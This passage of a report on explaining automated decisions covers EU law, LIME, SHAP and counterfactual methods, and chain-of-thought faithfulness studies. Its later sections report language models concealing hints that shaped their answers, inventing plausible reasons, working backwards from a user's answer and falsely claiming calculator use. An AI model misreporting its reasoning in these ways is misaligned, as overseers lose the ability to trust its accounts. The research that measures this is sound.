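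Other rulings limit what people can obtain. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court decided that the macroeconomic statistics a credit bureau feeds into its scoring algorithm are not in themselves personal data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules* reports that the court set aside part of a 2025 judgment that had faulted the bureau for withholding them. A person's right to a copy of their data therefore does not automatically cover every number needed to repeat the calculation. The same article of the GDPR separately grants a right to an explanation of the logic, so a bureau may still have to describe how such statistics affected a score.

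The EU's Court of Justice has also allowed companies to refuse some access requests altogether. Its press release *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026) summarizes a case about an optician's newsletter, in which the court held that a request can be abusive if the person makes it solely to claim compensation afterwards. Someone who was refused a loan and wants to understand or contest the decision has a different purpose.

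*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) compares the GDPR's right to explanation with the one that the AI Act will add. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the decision's "main elements". It covers certain decisions based on the output of high-risk systems, including those that a person makes with the system's help, whereas the GDPR's right concerns solely automated decisions. A lender would have to state, for instance, whether an employee considered the score of 0.77 alongside other evidence or just followed it. The model's formula does not contain this information. Experts still disagree about how detailed these explanations must be, but "main elements" suggests something much shorter than a trace.

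### From formula to legal rule

In ruling 2270 of 2019, Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, required public bodies that use an algorithm to accompany its technical formula with an explanation that translates the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that both citizens and judges can understand it. Teachers had complained about software that the education ministry used to assign them to schools, in some cases far from home. The court allowed public bodies to automate such decisions, but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that judges must be able to review in full.

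Translated into words, the credit formula is a rule that eight more years at one address cancel out one missed payment, as does another 1,600 euros of monthly income. The translation doesn't change the mathematics, but it lets a judge compare the rule with the Consumer Credit Directive and ask whether a long tenancy should make up for a missed payment.

Translating the formula also makes it possible to check the programmers' work. If the law ranks teachers by seniority but the translated formula puts distance first, the software is applying the wrong rule, even if anyone can reliably reproduce its results. A public body using a large neural network would find the Italian requirement very hard to meet, because nobody knows how to turn millions of weights into such a rule without losing much of what the network does.

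### Which reviewers can use the formula

A technical expert can explain an output from a small model with the actual formula, the inputs and a record linking them to the decision. For a neural network, the expert also needs a working copy and time to experiment with it.

A judge can accept the expert's rerun as evidence that the output came from the model the company says it used. To rule on whether the decision was lawful, the judge needs the translated rule or, for a network, the expert's findings about which facts affected the result.

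A regulator examining thousands of decisions has little use for a separate trace of each one. It can learn more from the general formula and from the developers' choice of target, data and error measure, so the maximalist conception suits regulators best.

The affected person needs to know which data the company used and what would have changed the result. Most people cannot test such an explanation themselves, so the company should also keep the mathematical account for a court or regulator. If it keeps only the letter explaining the result to that person, nobody can later check whether the letter was true.

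## Do explanation methods show what the model actually did?

An inherently interpretable model, such as the lender's formula, shows exactly how it turns an input into an output. The methods developers use to explain more complex models describe only how the output changes when the input changes, which can be true and useful without revealing the steps in between. Different methods also often give conflicting explanations of the same decision, and the organisation that made the decision usually picks the method.

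The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three are post hoc, meaning people apply them to a finished model to account for an output it has already produced. A language model can also write out reasons for its own answer, but those reasons raise different problems.

### Interpretable models

Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, list four kinds of machine-learning model that researchers recognise as interpretable: linear models, decision trees, rule lists and decision sets. A decision tree asks a series of questions about a case, and the other two rule-based kinds consist of if-then statements. A reader can follow the branch or rule that applied. A linear model has the form:

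score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each feature x contributes its value multiplied by its weight b, as in the lender's formula for z. The formula is both the model and its explanation, so the explanation matches the model's calculation exactly. The formula does not show where the weights came from or whether the input data are correct.

A model's size also affects how interpretable it is, since nobody can read a decision tree with 10,000 branches. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, therefore treat interpretability as a spectrum. They add that even logistic regression is hard for an ordinary reader to interpret, because its weights act on the log-odds (z) and not directly on the probability.

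### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the disputed case, runs the original model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It chooses the simple model g that minimizes:

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here x′ is an altered copy, f is the original model and π is the weight for closeness. The penalty Ω grows with the complexity of g, for instance the number of features it uses.

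Suppose a consultant applies LIME to the lender's probability of default, using slightly altered copies of the refused applicant's data. This gives a straight-line approximation in which each missed payment adds about 14 percentage points, each extra 1,000 euros of monthly income subtracts about 9, and each year at the address subtracts about 2. The line correctly shows which factors raise or lower the risk, but the lender's curve bends, so the line becomes less accurate further from the applicant. According to the line, the applicant would need an income of about 5,000 euros a month to get the loan, whereas the real formula requires only 4,400.

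LIME therefore describes only how the model behaves near one case, not the model's internal steps or its behaviour elsewhere. The user must also choose how wide the neighbourhood is and how heavily to penalize complexity, and Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics does not determine either choice.

### SHAP: a comparison with other people

SHAP takes its method from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players. It starts from a comparison group, called the baseline or background data, and replaces the group's values with the applicant's one feature at a time. It records how much the output changes at each step and averages the changes over every possible order. The contribution of feature j is:

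φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

The sum covers every set J of features other than j, and d is the total number of features. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in J come before j. The term v(J) is the average output when the features in J have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the group's average output.

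In a linear formula the order makes no difference, so each contribution to z is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The refused applicant earns 2,000 euros, missed two payments and has spent four years at the address, which gives a z of 1.2.

| Feature | Against the average applicant (income 2.5, missed payments 0.5, years 6; z = −0.45) | Against the average refused applicant (income 1.8, missed payments 2.5, years 3; z = 1.8) |
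|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | +0.25 | −0.1 |
| Missed payments | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Years at address | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total difference in z | +1.65 | −0.6 |

Both columns are correct. Two missed payments is a high number among applicants in general but a low number among those the lender refused, so it counts against the applicant in the first column and in the applicant's favour in the second. The lender could use the second column to state truthfully, in a letter refusing the loan, that all three factors had helped the applicant.

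An applicant who knows the comparison values can recover the weight, since 1.2 divided by 1.5 and −0.4 divided by −0.5 both give 0.8. Without those values, the numbers are almost impossible to interpret, and in a nonlinear model the division does not work.

The choice of comparison group causes the same trouble in more realistic tests. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explains one credit score by comparing it with all customers, then with those who repaid, then with those who defaulted, and gets different feature importances each time. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes a feature that looks "protective" against rejection only because of the comparison group, and recommends choosing the group to fit the question. For someone who asks why they were refused, that suggests comparing them with people who were approved.

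Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they may request them. According to Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the rules let the lender select its reasons by comparing the applicant with those who only just passed or with everyone who applied. In their simulation, the largest factor for one applicant changed with the comparison group, although the model stayed the same. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency was the largest factor when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit was the largest when the comparison was with passing applicants who had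 more similar delinquency histories.

SHAP also hides how features work together. Suppose the lender added 1.0 to z for anyone with both a low income and a missed payment, and SHAP compared such a person with someone who had neither. Whichever feature SHAP adds second gets the whole 1.0. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns 0.5 to each feature, so a reader might think that solving one problem would remove half of the 1.0, when it would remove all of it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead.

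Mixing one person's values with another's can also create profiles that no real person could have. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, limit and utilization as one block, because changing the balance alone would leave a utilization figure that contradicts it.

### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have led to a different decision. Ideally, it is the nearest one. A program looks for the smallest change v that satisfies:

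decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

The refused applicant would have got the loan with no missed payments, an income of 4,400 euros, or sixteen years at the address. One missed payment combined with an income of 2,800 euros would also have been enough. Each statement is true and easy to understand, and the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that such information can satisfy the right to an explanation.

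Which change counts as smallest depends on the units. If the program measures income in thousands of euros, removing two missed payments is a change of 2 and the rise in income is a change of 2.4, so removing the missed payments is the smaller change. If it measures income in tens of thousands, the rise in income is a change of only 0.24 and becomes the smallest.

A counterfactual gives one route to approval and leaves out the others, along with any other factors that affected the decision. A lender can tell an applicant that fewer missed payments would have led to approval without revealing that years at address also count. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied a common type of black-box model, meaning one whose workings people cannot follow, to a standard 20-feature dataset of German loan applicants.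 They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so a lender can choose which one to send.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled two methods giving opposite results on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards a loan denial.

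The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that use gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) on four datasets. One dataset contained 4,937 defendants and their scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on this data, the two methods in 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the seven features in broadly opposite orders for at least several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which has more features. Their disagreement over neural networks was similar to or stronger than their disagreement over logistic regression.

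When the researchers divided photographs into large patches, the LIME and SHAP rankings of those patches had a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods ranked individual pixels instead, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate exercise, Krishna and colleagues showed people who use these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

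*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds a milder version of the problem in credit data. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them differently. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP, so a refusal letter that lists only the top few reasons could include it under one method and omit it under the other.

Disagreement alone does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to one case, while SHAP compares the case with a group. Even two correct SHAP explanations can conflict, as the lender's two columns show. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many conflicts to mathematical choices that users rarely see, and proposes a checklist for reporting them. Some differences are less defensible. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that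 SHAP is sensitive to how developers encode a feature and LIME to its own random sampling, and that the person who receives the explanation cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact.

### How closely they match the model

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by checking it against the model's behaviour. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues define a simplified model's fidelity as the share of cases in which it makes the same prediction as the original. They note that a post hoc approximation always scores below 100%. This measure suits LIME better than SHAP, which calculates feature contributions and makes no predictions of its own.

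The measured faithfulness of explanation methods varies greatly with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used sets of different models that solve the same problem about equally well. On Californian house prices, its rank-based faithfulness score was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. Random explanations would score about zero. On wine quality data, which has 11 correlated chemical measurements, the scores fell to 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME.

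*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that explanations tended to be less faithful for wrong predictions, especially with LIME. This is a problem for later review, because people who dispute a decision are presumably more likely than others to have received a wrong one. The paper also warns that some tests change inputs in much the same way as the explanation methods they assess, which can inflate the scores.

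A stricter test intervenes inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 internal features of a language model, which are patterns of activity isolated by researchers. It strengthened or weakened these features and compared the effects with the SHAP values. The values were moderately good at indicating which features mattered, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups. They did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down, which is usually the first thing a person contesting a decision needs to know.

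### Why better software will not solve the problem

Some of these failures follow from the mathematics. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when the features in a model do not interact, each gets the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a path from the baseline to the case.

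Suppose a reviewer uses the contributions to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting this behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip gives exactly 1. The proof works because SHAP also depends on how the model treats the comparison cases, which may be very different from the applicant. Changing a model's behaviour far from the applicant can give the contribution any chosen value without affecting the model's behaviour near the applicant. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a rise in the applicant's income, and SHAP can still assign income the same contribution in both.

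The theorem covers the worst case, so the team also tested trained networks. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the explanations predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

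Users do draw such conclusions from Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A value of zero does not establish this, because it can also result from effects that cancel out across the comparison group.

The theorem does not apply to linear models like the lender's, because a reviewer can recover their behaviour from the contributions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) find a similar pattern across several methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases. A SHAP explanation is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if the tree's depth is limited. Counterfactuals are uninformative for arbitrary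 smooth functions, but become informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

This result does not undermine the refused borrower's counterfactual. Whether "You would have got the loan with no missed payments" is true does not depend on how the model treats other people. But the borrower cannot infer from this statement how a complex model would treat a neighbour, or the same borrower with one missed payment.

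*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) shows that even when users pool their decisions and explanations, they often cannot verify that the explanations are trustworthy if they cannot run the model. *XAudit* (2022) finds counterfactual explanations extremely helpful to an auditor, but its proof for them concerns linear classifiers, which are already simple.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. A reviewer can check whether ten features affect an output by changing them many times and observing the result. In their example, about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change as the features change. That takes little computing for most models, but the reviewer needs access to the model.

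### When the explainer and the reviewer want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. A developer looking for a fault in their own model wants the most revealing explanation, and can try several methods and learn from the differences. A bank that has refused a customer wants an explanation that the customer cannot use against it. Most situations where the law requires explanations are adversarial.

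The bank can change the explanation without lying, because it has four legitimate choices: the method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data. An examiner would struggle to argue that any one of these choices was improper. In one of the team's examples, four methods explained the same model's prediction about the same person's income. SHAP gave great weight to the first of 12 features, while another method put most of the weight on the ninth. In another example, two models of diabetes data agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each. Researchers have also shown that a dishonest provider can deliberately make explanation methods produce misleading results.

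Bordt and colleagues then ask how an examiner could check the bank's explanation. The examiner would at least need to query the model, but could then test it for discrimination directly, without the bank's explanation. Even full access to the code and training data would not let the examiner verify the explanation, because there is no single correct attribution to compare it with.

This argument is strong for regulators and courts, which can demand access to the model. It is weaker for the refused borrower, who normally can't query the model and may have only the explanation. The law could also reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing the explanation method and the comparison group, or by making the bank choose both before it decides any cases. That would stop the bank from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant, but it could still choose a convenient model at the start.

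### The case for using interpretable models instead

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* urges developers to build interpretable models from the start. Rudin describes an explanation of a black box as a separate model meant to copy most of the black box's behaviour. If the copy were perfect, an organisation could use it and discard the original. Otherwise, the copy misdescribes the original in some cases, and the person reading it does not know which ones.

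Babic and Cohen illustrate this objection with a hypothetical law school that admits students based on their university grades and their score on the LSAT, an entrance test. On data for 150 students, a linear model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. The line and the boundary almost coincide near the average applicant. But an applicant with an LSAT score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, but the network requires at least 3.4.

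Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they stress that software has no intentions. They compare the school to someone who turns down a date by claiming never to go out with men under six feet, but a month later is dating a man who is 5 feet 8 inches tall. The stated reason fitted the first man, but it wasn't the rule the person actually followed. LIME similarly fits a new line for each applicant, so two applicants may receive different formulas even though the school applied the same model to both.

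An honest explanation can give different lines in different places, because a curve's slope varies. It becomes misleading when the school presents a local slope as its admission rule. The objection also applies less well to SHAP, because the lender's two columns are exact and mislead only a reader who does not know the comparison group.

Rudin's remedy can reduce accuracy in some fields. Babic and Cohen accept that the most accurate system may be one that nobody can interpret, particularly in medicine, and want organisations to face that choice openly. The invented school would make three more mistakes with the simpler model. A lender can measure its own loss of accuracy by training both kinds of model on the same data. Without that comparison, it has little basis for saying that it needs the complex one. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in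 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

### Simplified models in science

Simplification alone does not make an explanation false. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), a blog post, notes that the ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, but still explains how most gases behave. Engineers likewise use Newtonian physics to explain why an overloaded bridge would collapse. On this view, a simplified account of a model misleads only if it omits something that affects which changes to the input would have changed the result.

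That is a good test, and the methods pass it in some cases. The line that LIME fits to the lender's model correctly shows that missed payments raised the risk and that the applicant would have been approved with none. It fails on income, because its estimate of what the applicant would need is off by about 600 euros.

Unlike a physicist using the ideal gas law, a borrower who receives a LIME explanation doesn't know where it stops working. Physicists know roughly at what pressures the law fails, because they have tested it against real gases. The lender could check the line before sending the letter by running the real model at several incomes, and would find that 4,400 euros is enough.

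### Which legal duties the methods can help to meet

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* looks at fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability in European and partly German law. It concludes that each field needs explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them. The methods fall short mainly in correctness and in indicating how certain an explanation is.

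Explanation methods come closest to meeting a legal requirement when it concerns which factors counted in a decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give reasons that relate to factors it actually considered or scored. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes a version of Shapley values for this purpose that can be calculated just by running the model. A lender can meet the duty more convincingly if it also names the comparison group, because two lenders with identical models could give the same applicant different main reasons if they used different groups.

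A counterfactual that the lender has checked on the real model is often the most useful of the three for meeting a person's right to an explanation under the GDPR. It should come with a list of the data used, so that the lender cannot leave out an embarrassing factor.

In discrimination cases, an attribution supplied by the defendant is poor evidence. A low or zero contribution for age does not show that age had no effect, so the claimant's expert should rerun the model with a different age.

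None of the methods can meet a public authority's duty to give reasons on its own, because their results contain no legal rule. Bordt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt for the view that data protection law, too, requires justifying automated decisions more than explaining their heuristics. An official could use SHAP to learn that missed payments weighed heavily in a benefits decision, but would still have to show that the law allows missed payments to be considered.

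## Are a language model's stated reasons evidence of how it reached its answer?

Reasons a language model writes before its answer are some evidence of how it reached that answer, because the model uses this text when it produces the answer. The text can still leave out a factor that decided the case. Reasons the model gives afterwards, when asked, are much weaker evidence. Either way, a reviewer has to test the stated reasons, usually by changing the facts and running the model again.

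Many researchers assume that chain of thought (CoT), the steps a model writes out on the way to an answer, can be used to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used CoT and estimated that 244 of them treated it this way. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Reasons before and after the answer

Each token a language model writes depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. Suppose a benefits agency gives a model a claim file and asks it to reason before deciding. The model writes that the medical report is eight months old and that the rules require one from the last six months, then writes "Refuse". The sentences about the report are part of its input when it writes that last word.

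If the agency asks only for a decision, the model writes "Refuse" straight away. When a caseworker then asks why, the model generates reasons from the file and the word "Refuse". Those reasons cannot have influenced the decision, because the model generated them afterwards.

Even reasoning that comes before the answer may have little to do with it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt P to an answer A, one of which passes through the written reasoning C:

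P → C → A

P → A

The model can still use the whole file when it writes "Refuse". If the claimant's nationality affects the answer directly, rather than through the stated reasons, the sentences about the medical report may be true and may fully justify the refusal, but they don't explain it, because the model would have refused without them.

The way language models learn makes it likely that their stated reasons will differ from how they reached their answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, points out that a model learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training data. It learns to do the task itself by a different process, so the two need not match.

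*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to match its computation, each of which needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons that fit it | Add a cue that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
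| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Remove or alter steps and see whether the model does worse |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse |

According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes results for a full set of such tests. A reviewer therefore can't look up how far to trust a given model's reasoning.

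### The hint test

The test that adds a cue goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and three co-authors. According to the online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned it.

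*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was no reason to trust a chain more.

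Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered a question without a hint. It then got the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favoured it. Young counted the hint as influential only if the model switched to that option, and then had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

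faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

Models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints overall. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, though model size made little difference. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those indicating that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

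In a simpler count of keywords, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. An agency that keeps the answer but discards the reasoning may lose the only written trace of what influenced the model.

The newest measurements come from *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study run largely by automated research software from Redwood Research. It found that all 30 models tested, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini, still follow hints. Anthropic had stated in its documentation that recent models hardly used hints any more, which would make the test useless. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned doing so.

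Every model also disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because models sometimes solve a question on a second try without needing the hint. Excluding the questions where this could happen left a gap of 19 points.

These percentages are uncertain. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints and a more lenient judge explain part of the difference. The 30-model study could not reproduce Anthropic's DeepSeek figures either. In that study, an older Claude model found much less faithfulness than a newer one did in the same transcripts. Most of the newest commercial models also show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been mentioned in the full text.

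In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving something out is different from misreporting it. A short text cannot list everything that happened in a huge network. In some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

This is a fair defence of the text as a partial account, but it is less help to a reviewer who wants to know whether a particular factor affected the decision. If nationality changed the outcome of a benefits claim, a text that is accurate about everything else still omits the fact the claimant needs.

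### Changing the reasoning itself

Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it. The models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

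A model's reasoning text can affect its answer, as Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The team then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, with an instruction to leave that item out. The share of lists with the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and on the reason given in the inserted sentence.

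The team then asked each model why it had left the item out. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the three models reported it in 1%, 5% and 18% of cases. When it was milder, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, they reported it in 14%, 35% and 71%. In the remaining cases, the models usually gave a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields, which would justify leaving Einstein out but was not why they had done so.

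The set-up is artificial, because a model's reasoning doesn't normally contain sentences written by someone else. But it lets the researchers know the true cause of the answer, which a reviewer of a real decision almost never knows.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace the steps by which a model produced one output, so those steps can be compared with the model's own account. The steps are hard to show in terms of neurons, because a single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things and a reader can't interpret a list of active ones.

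Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. For each prompt, they added a correction wherever the imitation differed from the original. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output, discarded the weak links, and grouped related features by hand and labelled each group.

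The result is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by intervening in that model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento.

The researchers also asked Claude for 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorized table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

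Claude's reply is a sound justification, since anyone who follows the schoolbook method will find that 95 is right, but it is a false explanation of how the model reached that answer. Because the steps contain no errors, a reviewer who checked them all would still be wrong about what the model did.

In another case, the model gave its reasoning before its answer but worked backwards from the user's answer. It had to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do unaided, and multiply it by 5. The user mentioned having got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and then presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (In radians the true value is about 0.755.) Without the user's suggestion, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. When given an easy square root instead, it did the calculation it described.

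Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs covered a small part of what the model was doing. In the cases of false reasoning, the team knew roughly what it was looking for. The graphs also did not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, so they could not show, for example, why the model picked up the user's 4.

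Researchers have since extended the graphs to trace attention as well. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a system that describes the model's computation in words, layer by layer, for each token of its reasoning. A trained classifier then uses these descriptions to detect unfaithful reasoning. Both methods require access to the model's internals.

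### When the model needs to write things down

The hints in these tests are very easy to use. A model can use "the answer is A" without mentioning it, so the omission may not be surprising. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports results for hints that are harder to use.

METR used mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, with whole-number answers that they were very unlikely to guess. It then gave the model one of 131 clues. Some clues stated the answer, while others required several steps of arithmetic or solving a puzzle hidden in an email. A correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. METR also tested whether the model could work out each clue without writing anything.

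In 21,272 runs where the model needed to write out steps to use the clue, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's, because a model passed if it wrote out the steps without admitting that they came from a clue. The prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which they otherwise often ignored.

Another language model, given only the problem and the solver's text, detected 99.3% of the cases of clue use but wrongly flagged about 4% of honest solutions. Suppose a similar detector examined 1,000 benefits decisions, of which 10 relied on something improper. It would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 38 others, so a flag would be a reason to investigate a decision but not enough to find it improper.

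METR's result supports relying on written reasoning for long calculations and complicated plans. It gives less support for relying on it to detect discrimination, because a foreign name or a postcode can affect a model's answer without the model writing anything down. The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that model stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond examining its chain of thought.

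### Do models know anything about themselves?

The addition example suggests that a model's account of itself is just a good guess at how someone would do the task, much as people explain their own choices with a general theory of what is plausible. The best evidence that it is more than a guess comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They reasoned that a true explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

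They had 18 models judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether a person earned more than $50,000, and explain each answer. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

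If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of their original errors. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The models' explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, but left most of the predictors' errors uncorrected.

To test whether this reflected self-knowledge, the team replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. The models therefore seem to have some self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from information another capable model could supply.

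Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It let the car drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, the model chose to make the car swerve.

### What a reviewer can do with stated reasons

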